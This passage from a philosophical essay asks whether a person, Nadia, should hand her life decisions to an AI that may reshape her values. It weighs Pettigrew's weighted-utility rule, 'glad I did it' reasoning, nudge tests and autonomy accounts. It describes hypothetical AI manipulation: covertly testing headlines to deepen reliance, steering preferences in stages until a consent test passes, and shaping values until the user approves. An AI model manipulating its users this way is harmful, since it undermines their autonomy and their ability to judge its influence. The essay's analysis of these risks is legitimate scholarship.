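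If people can want something more without liking it more, Nadia's utility of 18 is harder to interpret. Pettigrew's utilities measure how strongly people want things, so someone who is sadder each week to stop talking to a chatbot may have a rising utility for it even if they enjoy the conversations less. Suppose that after ten years Nadia would be distraught to lose the AI but enjoyed her life no more than she does now. If her desire for the delegated life had reached 18, the aggregate utility rule would still favour delegating at any weight above 1/4.

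### What would have changed anyway

People's values can change over ten years with or without an AI, so isolating the AI's effect requires comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar, but most of these trials compared one use of AI with another. The control group in Hackenburg's experiments also talked to an AI, and Rahman's control group read a text written by one. Kirk and colleagues compared warmer and colder versions of the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group with no AI, though their main results compare the flattering AI with the neutral one. If every version changed people in the same way, comparing versions would not reveal the change. For example, sadness at the end of conversations rose with all of Kirk's chatbots, and the difference between warm and cold versions shows only part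 of that rise.

Kirk and colleagues compared a month of conversations with a single one, but they did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Participants who discussed politics for a month reported better emotional health than those who had one conversation. The conversations may have improved their emotional health, or the people who signed up for a month may have differed from the start.

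Even a perfect trial would measure an average change, which could be zero if an AI made half its users more independent and the other half less so. Nadia wants to know how her later self would differ from the person she would have become without the AI, but nobody can observe that person once she has delegated. A long trial could measure how much people like her tend to change, but it would be difficult to run for ten years because many people in the control group would probably start using AI.

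### How the measured changes compare with Nadia's

These studies show clearly that AI can change beliefs, and that a small part of the change can last for months. They also show that AI can change momentary preferences, including which values a person puts first while making a judgement. The studies of habit and attachment covered three or four weeks and mostly found small changes in what people said they felt or would do. None of the studies shows that an AI changed anyone's lasting values.

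We can compare how far each change goes towards reversing a preference, although survey points can't be converted into Nadia's utilities. In the three-week trial, people with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering AI, the gap was 0.13 points, about three quarters smaller. If delegation shrank Nadia's gap of 4 by three quarters, her later self would rate the delegated life at about 5, and delegating would score below 6 at every weight. In the example, her preference instead goes from 4 in favour of the self-run life to 17 in favour of the delegated one, a swing of more than five times the original gap. The closest experimental result is that 48% of opponents changed sides after talking to an AI, but each did so on a single policy, and the researchers asked them straight after the conversation.

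Small effects could still add up over ten years if enough of each one lasts until the next conversation. Suppose every conversation moves Nadia by the same amount, and a fraction f of the accumulated change remains when the next one starts. The total then approaches 1/(1 − f) times the effect of one conversation, which is twice that effect if half remains each time and a hundred times if 99% remains. If nothing remains, as seems to be true of the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, thousands of conversations have no more effect than one. None of these studies measured f for a lasting value. Extending a short trend can't replace that measurement, because a rise in sadness of about 2 points a week would reach about 1,000 after ten years on a scale that stops at 100.

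There are also reasons to expect more change in Nadia's case than in any of these trials. Her AI could persuade her and choose what she sees while she also forms a habit of using it and grows attached to it, and this would go on for years. The model that Kirk and colleagues used was also far smaller than the leading systems of the time. So a change as large as Nadia's is possible, but the measurements don't show that it is likely.

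That doubt gives Nadia a reason not to delegate, because her present self rates the delegated life at only 2. If she is no more than 25% confident, given this evidence, that the AI will change her as described, she should not delegate, whatever weight she gives her later self.

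## Whether the later self's approval can justify the choice

Nadia's credences, weights and utilities are hard to estimate, so she might hope to decide without them. She knows that if she delegates and the AI changes her as described, her later self will be delighted. She could therefore reason that she should delegate because she will be glad she did.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out how ordinary this reasoning is. Harman is choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works on the paper, and concludes that she should. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can also predict that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, and this seems a poor reason to conceive at fourteen. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would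 otherwise have happened, rather than having a warm feeling.

### Glad either way

Pettigrew points out that the reasoning could be used to show either that an option is permissible or that it is mandatory. Showing that it is permissible takes one premise, that if I choose the option, I will afterwards give its outcome a higher utility than I give the outcome I would otherwise have had. Showing that it is mandatory takes the further premise that if I choose the alternative, I will not be glad of that. Someone who would be glad of an evening run might be just as glad of an evening with a film, so their gladness about the run can't by itself make the run mandatory.

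Nadia, too, would be glad of whichever choice she made, by 18 to 1 if she delegated and by 6 to 2 if she didn't. The reasoning therefore permits both options and requires neither, so it can't help her choose between them.

Harman argues that someone who will be glad whichever option she chooses can still choose wrongly. Her example is a fourteen-year-old who could conceive now or wait until her twenties. The girl will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice. But her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and she can see this. So in Harman's view, later gladness doesn't even show that a choice is permissible.

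### What the reasoning leaves out

Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if a person reasonably believes they will later have a reasonable preference, and will be in no worse a position to judge than they are now, they should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth doesn't change, so a person can treat a better-informed later self as an expert. But a preference can become reasonable because a person comes to love someone new, even if they have learned nothing. The young mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains her child because she loves the child, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, she doesn't have this reason, because there is no child for her to love.

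Pettigrew explains the failure differently, using the case of Deborah, who has decided to have a baby. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would much rather have the healthy child, but if she conceived now, she would bond with that child and prefer it to any other, so she would be glad she hadn't waited.

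Pettigrew argues that the reasoning fails here because it leaves out what Deborah wants now. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she now values having the healthy child at 10 and the ill child at 2, and would later value life with either child at 12. If her present and later values are weighted equally, waiting averages 11 and conceiving now averages 7. Her later self would be equally pleased either way, so her present preference determines which option scores higher.

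This explanation works only if the later selves are about equally pleased, as Pettigrew stipulates. If Deborah's bond with an ill child were so intense that she came to value that life at 24, conceiving now would score 13 at equal weights and beat waiting. Under his rule, gladness isn't enough to justify a choice, but a choice like Deborah's can still come out best if the gladness is strong enough. Nadia's later selves are not equally pleased either.

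Pettigrew also thinks the reasoning compares the wrong utilities. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 5 to reading a bleak novel and 5 to reading a frothy one, and knows they will be glad to have read whichever they choose. The bleak one would lower their spirits, so they would then value having read it at 2 and the frothy one at 1. The frothy one would cheer them up, so they would then value having read it at 9 and the bleak one at 6. If their present and future utilities get equal weight, the bleak novel averages 3.5 and the frothy one 7. They would be glad to have read the bleak novel because 2 is more than 1, but the choice depends on comparing 2 with 9, the utilities they would have for the book they actually read.

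Nadia makes the same mistake if she is swayed by the gap between 18 and 1. She should compare the 18 with the 6 that her later self would give the self-run life if she had lived it. She should also consider what her present self thinks of both lives.

A person can be right to choose something they won't be glad of. Pettigrew imagines a café that serves pills as a starter. One pill comes with lemon sorbet and makes people love it, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The other comes with the ice cream and makes people hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less. A customer who takes the first pill will wish they had the ice cream, but they should obviously still order that menu. People can prefer a different outcome afterwards without thinking they chose badly.

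Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even when someone uses it to choose an evening run over a film. To repair it, the runner would have to add two premises. The first is that they don't already prefer the film, or that they will value having run for long enough to make up for this. The second is that they will value having run more than they would have valued having seen the film. Harman thinks the reasoning is usually good, because later gladness is normally a sign that a choice would be best in the ways the person should care about. She says it goes wrong when the gladness has some other source, such as love for a particular child.

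The two views are closer than they seem. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, observes that the deadline, or how much the paper will improve, justifies working on the paper, and that the predicted gladness is only a sign of this. The premises Pettigrew adds are also usually true in everyday cases, which would explain why the reasoning seems sound. But Pettigrew denies that there is one true utility function, so he can't treat gladness as a sign of what is objectively best. Harman and Pettigrew also disagree about disability. Harman thinks deaf adults who oppose curing deafness in babies are relying on a version of this reasoning. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Pettigrew rejects her reading of the disability rights literature, and Howard doubts her assumption.

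### The "as judged by themselves" test

People also use this reasoning to justify influencing someone else. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) defends people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has improved their welfare. The test is hypothetical, so the nudger has to work out what the person would say afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no biases in their reasoning. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) adds that the test should consider whether the person is glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. This is meant to protect people who would rather make their own mistakes.

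The protection fails in Nadia's case. Her present self wants to run her own life, but her shaped self no longer minds who runs it, so she would approve of the AI's influence as well as its results. More evidence and time wouldn't change this, because her approval comes from changed values rather than a mistake.

Sunstein and L. A. Paul have since argued, in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think another measure of welfare might settle such cases, although the lives in question may be hard to compare. The lack of a single answer matters more when the influencer controls which choice the person makes. An AI could steer Nadia towards delegating or away from it, and she would approve afterwards either way.

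Fabian and Dold (2022) object in *Agentic preferences* that counting approval after the event permits manipulation. Their example is a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food. Its supporters argued that customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size also suggests how much it is normal to eat, so a smaller plate may introduce a bias where there was none. Customers could be equally satisfied whether the smaller plate corrected a bias or introduced one.

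Howard considers how the test applies to parents, whose decisions help shape what their children will want. An old circus clown once said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically, and that he was grateful. The father might well have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard says the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that one course of action would produce. The father should also have considered what his son would think if he grew up with his legs intact. An AI that considered both of Nadia's possible futures would find one later self in favour of delegation and one against it. It could no longer cite the approval of the shaped self alone, but the comparison would not settle what it should do.

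### Pettigrew's replacement

A simple fix would be to require approval both before and after the nudge. The AI would then have to leave Nadia alone, because her present self objects. Pettigrew thinks this is on the right track but fails if approval means only preferring the result at each time. He describes someone who values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. If they stay child-free, their values won't change, and they will slightly regret it. If they adopt, they will value their life as a parent at only 12, though they will value the child-free life even less, at 8. They prefer to adopt before the choice and would still prefer it afterwards, so a nudge to adopt would meet the requirement. But they would surely do better to stay child-free. The case is also a problem for a principle that Harman leaves open, that people should do whatever they will be glad of doing and would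 regret not doing.

Pettigrew proposes that the person's approval should depend on their decision-making utilities, the weighted averages his rule uses. A nudge is legitimate if those averages favour it both before and after it happens. He applies this to the unhappy parent and to a happy one, who now values being a parent at 8 and being child-free at 12 but would come to value being a parent at 128. In both cases he assumes a weight of 3/4 for the present self and 1/4 for the later self. The same weights can be applied to Nadia.

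| Person | Prefers the change now | Prefers it afterwards | Score for changing | Score for staying the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy parent | Yes | Yes | 99 | 120 |
| Happy parent | No | Yes | 38 | 12 |
| Nadia | No | Yes | 6 | 6 |

The new test gives the right result for the unhappy parent. But it also permits the government to nudge the happy parent into adopting, the kind of nudge that made Pettigrew doubt the original test. He accepts this because, on his view, the person's own weighted values now support adopting. With these numbers, adopting scores higher whenever the later self's weight is above 1/30, so the result is hard to avoid. If the later self's utility is large enough, it can therefore legitimise a nudge that the present self doesn't want, just as it can justify a choice.

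Nadia's score is a tie, so the AI's influence would fail. If the AI could make her shaped self value the delegated life at 19 instead of 18, delegating would score 6.25 and the influence would pass. Asking her again after the change adds little protection, because her shaped self then sets the weights and will approve if she gives herself any weight above 1/4.

The test can also allow a change in stages that it would forbid all at once. Suppose Nadia gives each later self a weight of 0.2 and could hand over half of her decisions before handing over the rest. Delegating everything at once scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, so the AI may not steer her towards it. But suppose she now values half-delegation at 5 and would value it at 11 after trying it. That first step scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 11 = 6.2, so the AI may steer her towards it. By then she might value full delegation at 10, and would still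 come to value it at 18. Full delegation would then score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 11.6, against 11 for staying at half-delegation, so the AI could steer her towards the second step too. Giving her past self a weight of 0.1 wouldn't change this result. To prevent it, the AI would have to judge the whole sequence by the values and weights Nadia had at the start.

Nadia may not have set any weights at the start, as Pettigrew recognises. Governments face the same difficulty when they nudge people to save for a pension, because many people have never decided how much their retired selves should count. In such cases, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, the person would have set weights that favoured it. Without that requirement, a government could shape its citizens' ends as it liked. He objects to letting so powerful an actor decide what people want. He doesn't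 think the problem is a loss of autonomy, at least on the common view that people are autonomous if they endorse their ends and how they came to have them, since the happy parent endorses both. His objection is about governments, but he suggests that it may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. That would include an AI that managed Nadia's money, work, news and friendships.

The AI differs from a government in two ways. Nadia would have invited it to make decisions for her, although letting it manage her money is not the same as letting it change what she wants. It would also know far more about her. Pettigrew suggests inferring a person's weights from what they say, their past choices, and what similar people say and do. He thinks this would be difficult for a government. It might be much easier for an AI with years of Nadia's records, but after a few years those records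 would increasingly describe a person whom the AI had already influenced.

### Self-validation

Self-validation occurs when an option scores well only because it produces a self that likes it. To check for this, we can replace the later self's utility for an option with the present self's and see whether the option still wins. Delegating then scores 2 instead of 2 + 16w, so if it won before, that win was self-validating. Ordering the sorbet menu would still win, assuming the customer already wants a dessert they will enjoy, because their present self prefers that menu too.

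Training as a nurse also fails this check, because Nadia would prefer a nurse's life only after the work had changed her. So self-validation can't be enough to condemn a choice, unless people should never take up anything they would have to learn to love. But when a choice is self-validating, the later self's approval gives the present self no independent reason to make it.

Howard discusses a case from John Rawls that raises the same worry. A psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up a philosophical belief for a new one and later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The patient's later gladness doesn't justify the treatment if the only explanation for it is that the treatment caused it. However, Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later endorsement too quickly. All values have causes, and the patient might come to have reasons for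 the new belief that she could defend independently. Children who are glad that their parents made them learn the piano can often say what is good about playing it.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that makes them wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and Parfit will give them all the drug they need. The injections bring no pleasure. If the quality of a life depended on the sum of its satisfied desires, the person should welcome the drug, because they would satisfy a very strong desire every day. Most people would refuse it. Parfit suggests that a more plausible theory would count only a person's preferences about their life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole.

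Pettigrew's utilities are already attitudes to whole outcomes, so his rule doesn't add up the daily cravings. Suppose someone gives their ordinary life 6 and the same life with the drug 5. If they would still give the life with the drug 5 once addicted, taking the drug scores 5 at every weight and they should refuse. But if the drug also made them love being an addict, so that they valued that whole life at 18, taking it would score 5 + 13w, where w is the weight on the addicted self. That is better than refusing at any weight above 1/13. Nadia's AI resembles this stronger drug because it leaves her delighted with her life as a whole, so counting only attitudes to whole lives doesn't protect her.

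People can also come to approve of a life because they can't have another. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Suppose that after ten years of delegation Nadia can no longer manage money or find work for herself, and therefore dismisses the self-run life as tedious. This could explain why she gives it 1. Pettigrew's rule ignores that number, so her dismissal of the self-run life can't by itself make delegating score higher. But people may also learn to love a situation they are stuck in, and if Nadia's 18 came about in this way, the rule would still count it.

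The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone when judged from one point in their life and bad when judged from another. Once a transformative experience has given a person the preference, satisfying it may be better for them than living any other way, even if their earlier self would have done better to change differently. So after ten years Nadia might have good reason to keep the AI, but this would not show that she had good reason to start using it, just as the young mother's love for her child does not show that she should have conceived at fourteen.

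### When approval is good evidence

A later self's approval is more useful when it corrects a false belief. Suppose Nadia gives the delegated life only 2 partly because she expects it to be lonely, and then learns from people who have delegated for years that they see more of their friends than before. If this raises her present utility for the delegated life to 7, delegating beats the self-run life's 6 at every weight, and she no longer needs to rely on her shaped self's values. This works only if what those people report is accurate and concerns something she already cares about. Harman gives the example of an explorer who will find misleading evidence of a great discovery and be glad to have made the trip, but predicting that gladness gives the explorer no reason to go.

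*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) defends relying on what parents say. It argues that even if a woman couldn't imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand, she could still decide rationally by listening to people who know the value of these experiences. One objection is that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. This objection is stronger against parents' overall verdicts than against their reports of how parenthood affected their sleep, work and friendships, which someone who doesn't yet have children can judge by their own values.

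In recovery from addiction, later approval often has more support. Suppose a heavy drinker gives a life of drinking 6 and a sober life 2, but would give the sober life 18 after stopping. These are Nadia's numbers, so the threshold is again 1/4 if the later self would still give a life of drinking 6. But people who keep drinking often come to hate their lives. Suppose the drinker's later self would give it only 1. If the later self has the same weight w either way, continuing to drink scores 6 − 5w and stopping scores 2 + 16w, so stopping wins at any weight above 4/21, or about 0.19. A more striking difference is that the drinker would be glad only of stopping, whereas Nadia would be glad either way.

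While they are still drinking, many drinkers also want to be sober. In Pettigrew's terms they are tempted, like Bill on his deathbed, and the 6 is too high for how much they value the life they lead. When they are later glad to have stopped, they are expressing a value they already had, whereas Nadia does not already want to delegate.

It also matters whether the approval lasts once the influence has ended. A former drinker who is still glad of her treatment ten years after leaving a clinic no longer depends on its encouragement. Nadia's later self would give her opinion while the AI was still choosing her news and arranging her social life. She could learn more from people who had delegated for years and then lived without the AI long enough to readjust. If they were relieved to be without it, their earlier delight probably depended on its continuing influence. If they still wanted it back,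 they might have learned something about the delegated life that Nadia doesn't know, or the AI might have changed their values permanently.

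## Weights that depend on how the later values were formed

Nadia would need weights that depend on how her values changed in order to treat her later self as a nurse differently from her shaped self. Pettigrew doesn't propose such weights, but his rule allows them because a self's weight can differ from one state to another.

### Four rules

Suppose Nadia would ordinarily give her present self a weight of 0.6 and her later self 0.4. Delegating then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 18 = 8.4, which is more than 6. She could correct for the AI's influence in at least four ways.

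The simplest is to give a shaped self no weight. The present self then has all of it, and delegating scores 2.

A more moderate rule discounts the later self's weight by the share θ of the change in Nadia's values that the AI caused. That weight falls to 0.4 × (1 − θ), and her present self gets the rest. Delegating then scores 8.4 − 6.4θ, which is above 6 as long as θ is below 0.375.

A replacement rule keeps the weight at 0.4 but uses the utilities Nadia would have had without the AI in place of the shaped self's. Her values would have stayed as they are, so each self assigns the delegated life a utility of 2, and it scores 2 at any weight.

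A process rule gives the later self her full weight of 0.4 if the change comes about in a way that Nadia accepts, and no weight otherwise. Nadia must know beforehand how the AI is likely to influence her, the AI must not hide what it is doing, and she must be able to slow or stop the change.

| Rule | Later self's weight | Utility used for the delegated life | Score for delegating | Score for not delegating |
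|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4 | 18 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Zero weight | 0 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Discount | 0.4 × (1 − θ) | 18 | 8.4 − 6.4θ | 6 |
| Replacement | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Process rule | 0.4 or 0 | 18 | 8.4 or 2 | 6 |

To apply the discount, Nadia needs to measure θ, and the natural measure is the share of the change that would not have happened without the AI. In the original case that is the whole change, so θ is 1 and delegating scores 2, the same as when her later self gets zero weight. Suppose instead that she would have grown tired of paperwork and come to rate the delegated life 14 even without the AI, while still rating the self-run life 6. The AI then accounts for 4 points of a 16-point rise, so θ is 0.25, her later self's weight is 0.3 and delegating scores 6.8. The replacement rule also gives 6.8, from 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14. The two rules agree whenever θ is measured this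 way, because cutting the weight by a quarter changes the score as much as cutting the rise by a quarter.

### What the rules get right

Under the discount or the replacement rule, an AI can't improve the score for delegating by making Nadia love it more. Suppose the AI raised her utility for the delegated life to 102, when it would have reached 14 anyway. The AI then caused 88 points of the 100-point rise, so her later self's weight falls to 0.048 and delegating still scores 6.8. Giving her later self zero weight also removes the reward for manipulation.

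Unlike weighting by closeness, these rules can do this without penalising people for changing. If Nadia trained as a nurse, the work would change her values without any influence from the AI. Her later self would keep a weight of 0.4 and nursing would score 8.4, so she should train.

Zero weight is the crudest rule, because the later self gets no weight whether the AI caused all of the change or only a little of it. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to let the AI do her taxes. She rates letting it do them 5 and doing them herself 4. She expects to be happier with life in ten years, and without the AI she would then rate the two options 11 and 10. Using the AI would also make her slightly fonder of it, so she would rate letting it do them 12. All of these selves would rather let the AI do the taxes. But if the later self gets no weight because of that slight fondness, letting the AI do them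 scores 5, while doing them herself scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. Under the discount or the replacement rule, letting the AI do them scores 7.4, which is higher than 6.4.

Another advantage of the replacement rule is that the same two people score both options, Nadia now and Nadia as she would have been without the AI, and each person's weight is the same for both options. The rule therefore can't favor an option that both of them like less. The choice of zero on the later self's scale also doesn't matter, since adding 20 to all of her numbers would raise both options by the same amount. The drawback is that the delegated life is scored by someone who never lived it, whose opinion Pettigrew's average deliberately leaves out. If Nadia would discover something good about the delegated life by living it, that discovery wouldn't affect the score.

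### Histories that make a value one's own

The process rule needs an account of which processes are acceptable, and philosophers have looked for one in their work on autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements under competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the desires a person acts on be in some sense their own. One popular test of authenticity is whether the person endorses the desire on reflection. Nadia's shaped self would pass, since she approves of everything about the arrangement. But the encyclopedia points out that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as the desires they are judging.

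On historical accounts, a person's autonomy with respect to a desire therefore depends on how they came to have it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an influential version by John Christman. On Christman's version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

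The result for Nadia depends on facts about the AI that the original case leaves open. Suppose it tells her every three months what it has recommended and how her choices have shifted, shows her arguments against delegation, and lets her switch it off for a month without losing anything. If she reads all this and keeps using it, Christman's conditions may well hold. They fail if the AI tests which headlines make her rely on it more without telling her, and she would have objected had she known.

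Gradual change can get round these conditions even if the AI is open, much as it can get round Pettigrew's test for nudges. By the sixth year, the AI has already influenced the person reading the reports, so she may accept a step that Nadia would have refused at the start. Her new values may be the only thing inhibiting her reflection.

Mele's best-known cases involve sudden change. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) includes a version of one about two fathers. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty, worked on himself for years and became a devoted one. Paul was a selfish father who was content to be selfish, until scientists implanted much of Pat's outlook in him as he slept and erased whatever competed with it. The next day Paul reflects on his new values, embraces them and takes out a large loan for his daughter's college fees. Pat does the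 same. The two men reason equally well and endorse their values equally firmly, but only Pat seems to act freely. On one prominent view, this is because Paul's values bypassed his capacities to assess, endorse and sustain what he cares about.

Bypassing alone can't make an action unfree. Bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can influence a decision in this way, and nobody thinks this destroys a person's freedom. The philosophers De Marco discusses therefore add conditions. Some consider how large the change is. Michael McKenna counts only values that the person can't weaken or get rid of by the time they act and had no opportunity to assess with their own abilities.

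Mele's latest condition, which De Marco sets out, is stricter still. Under it, an action is unfree if the person was responsible for old values that ruled out even wanting to act that way, recent bypassing without their consent then changed those values suddenly and radically, and the new values leave them unable to do otherwise, except perhaps by drawing on other implanted values. Nadia's case doesn't meet most of these requirements. Her present values rank the delegated life lower but don't rule out wanting it, her change takes ten years, and she agreed to the arrangement, if not to the change. Mele offers the condition only as a sufficient one, so it doesn't imply that Nadia's later choices are free. But it gives her no reason to reduce her later self's weight, and an AI adviser seems most likely to cause slow, partly voluntary changes like hers.

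### Whether a shaped self can make her values her own

If a self can be denied weight because of how her values were formed, she might be able to regain it. De Marco compares Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators implant a single strong desire to punch her friend Jane. Judith can judge that desire by everything else she cares about, and would probably reject it. If she considered it and saw no reason to change it, she could later act on it freely. Paul can't test his new values this way, because he would be judging them by other values that the scientists implanted. De Marco calls cases like Paul's hard cases, and reported in 2021 that nobody who held this kind of view had fully solved them.

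Judging by her numbers, Nadia seems closer to Paul. Her rating for running her own life falls to 1, so she has largely lost the value she would have used to question the arrangement. If the AI had only given her a taste for delegation, she might still rate running her own life at 6 and notice the conflict.

Mele has suggested how someone like Paul might recover. Suppose Paul had always valued his own happiness above everything, the scientists left that value alone, and over the next year he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children. He can then embrace the implanted values as part of a life that serves what he always cared about most. Now suppose Nadia has always cared deeply about her sister, and after ten years of delegation finds that she has been a much better sister. She then has a reason to value the delegated life that doesn't depend on anything the AI changed. It would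 make sense to weight her later self in proportion to how much her new values are supported by values the AI left alone. But if Nadia could predict the benefit to her sister, it should already raise her present utility for the delegated life above 2.

Mikhail Valdman takes a more generous view, summarised in *Autonomy and History*. He holds that a desire becomes a person's own, whatever its origins, when they decide after deliberating that it is worth keeping and acting on. Nadia's shaped self could then get full weight after an afternoon's deliberation. That is too easy, since Paul also deliberated before he took out the loan. *Autonomy and History* objects that the test is too strict, because many autonomous desires have neither proper origins nor any such deliberation behind them. Most people, for example, never decided to love their home town. A process rule that required a good history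 for every value would disqualify much of what ordinary people want.

In his paper on autonomy, Pettigrew raises another difficulty, which he calls the problem of the fractured self. If autonomy requires people to endorse their preferences, and what they endorse changes as their preferences do, it is unclear when they must endorse them. If it is enough to endorse a preference while having it, a contented addict counts as autonomous. If the earlier self must endorse it, many people whose lives have changed profoundly don't count as autonomous. Pettigrew, for example, doesn't now endorse the preferences he would have as a parent.

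The process rule can be partly defended, because accepting a process isn't the same as endorsing its result. Pettigrew could think that loving a child is an acceptable way for a person to change, and still prefer his present values to the ones he would end up with. Nadia's present self could likewise accept or reject the AI's methods before they affect her. But the more she knows about where the methods lead, the harder it is for her to judge them separately from their results. If she rejects every process that ends with her loving the delegated life, her present self has a veto over the result. If she accepts an open process without any limit on its effects, raising her liking to 102 would raise the score for delegating to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 102 = 42. The process rule removes the reward for hidden manipulation, but an AI could still gain by changing her openly.

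A developer can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed, and Nadia can't accept or resist it if she hasn't noticed it either. In trials, people's attitudes to AI companions shifted although nobody had instructed the chatbots to shift them. If the process rule gives no weight to values formed this way, it will often have the same result as zero weight, but if it counts them, it offers no protection against unintended shaping.

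### Every value has outside causes

Nadia's present values also have causes. Perhaps she values her independence because her father praised her for it, or because of the books she read at sixteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that everything people do is a response to circumstances they don't control. It says the distinction between influences that undermine self-government and those that merely play a part in it is extremely elusive. Incompatibilists deny the distinction and hold that people don't govern themselves at all if causes beyond their control fully explain what they do. A rule that reduced the weight of every value with such a cause would give Nadia's present self no more weight than her later self.

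To avoid this, the rules need a reason to treat influence from an AI as worse than influence from a father, a book or a hospital. The best reason is probably that the AI could adjust what it does until Nadia approves. Working as a nurse might make her love nursing, but the work wouldn't change if it didn't. An AI that tracked her reactions could keep changing the news she saw and the people she spent time with until she approved, so her approval would be poor evidence that the life was good for her. This would justify a discount for influence that depends on its effect on her approval, whether it comes from an AI or a manipulative husband, but not for everything an AI happens to cause. If the AI merely found Nadia a place on a nursing course and the work itself changed what she wanted, her later self should keep most of its weight, even though she would never have become a nurse without the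 AI.

The AI's share is also hard to measure because, when causes interact, no single way of dividing the change between them is obviously correct. Suppose Nadia comes to love the delegated life because the AI took over her affairs in the same year that her mother fell ill, and neither event alone would have had this effect. She would not have changed without the AI, so its share is 1, but the same reasoning gives the illness a share of 1 too.

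The comparison with life without the AI may also become impossible. Suppose that in a few years almost everyone Nadia knows delegates, and that being around them would lead her to rate the delegated life 14 even if she never signed up. If the baseline is a life in which she alone has no AI, most of her change would have happened anyway, and delegating scores 6.8. But other people's AIs may have made them fond of delegation, in which case most of her 14 also comes from AI. If the baseline is a world with no AI, she might still rate the delegated life 2, but she might also have a different job and different friends, and delegation to an AI would not exist for her to have an opinion about. Using the first baseline has the perverse effect of removing the penalty for shaping once it is common enough, so Nadia would not be protected from an AI that changed everybody.

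### Improvement and stagnation

Suppose Nadia is shy and wants an AI coach to help her enjoy company. She now rates a sociable life 2 and her solitary life 6, and after coaching she would rate the sociable life 18. Because the AI causes the whole change, she should refuse under zero weight, the discount and the replacement rule. She could accept under all three if a human coach used the same words with the same effect. Under the process rule, she could accept either coach, provided she knows what the coaching involves and can stop.

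De Marco finds a similar tension in proposals to treat criminal offenders with drugs or brain stimulation without their consent. Other things being equal, the better such a treatment works at reforming someone, the more likely it is to reduce their freedom, because a large change in their attitudes both reforms them and makes the bypassing significant. A discount for AI influence has the same effect on improvements, since it is small when the AI changes little and largest when the AI has done the most for someone.

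Preventing a change can also interfere with a person's values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose that Nadia now rates the delegated life 7 and the self-run life 6, and that if left alone she would outgrow her taste for delegation and rate it 3. The AI keeps serving the preferences it has on record, she meets nothing that challenges them, and after ten years she still rates the delegated life 7. Zero weight and the discount correct only for changes, and her rating hasn't changed, so delegating scores 7 and wins. The replacement rule uses the 3 she would have reached, so delegating scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4, which is below 6, and she should decline. Of the four rules, only the replacement rule reliably detects stagnation, but it also depends most on having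 a baseline.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. It compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences change, and finds that each either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too risk-averse.

### When no self has any weight

A rule that takes weight away from one self has to give it to another. When Nadia first decides whether to delegate, the weight can go to her present self. Ten years later, when she decides whether to keep the AI, her present self is the one whose values the AI shaped, so it is less clear which self should get the weight.

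Pettigrew's case of Bill, the dying atheist who wants a priest, shows how discounting values because of their origin can go wrong. Brandt, who gave past values no weight, wanted to show that Bill should not call a priest, so he said that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and can be ignored. Pettigrew considers two readings of this. Brandt may have meant that the desire is impermissible, like a desire to kick puppies, but that judges people who want a priest too harshly. Or he may have meant that it arose in an impermissible way, like a desire that follows a knock on the head, in which case he was discounting Bill's new values because of their cause. On either reading, Bill's old values get no weight because they are past, and his new ones get none because they are not ideal. Nothing is left to guide his decision, so calling the priest is as acceptable as not calling, which is not what Brandt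 wanted to show.

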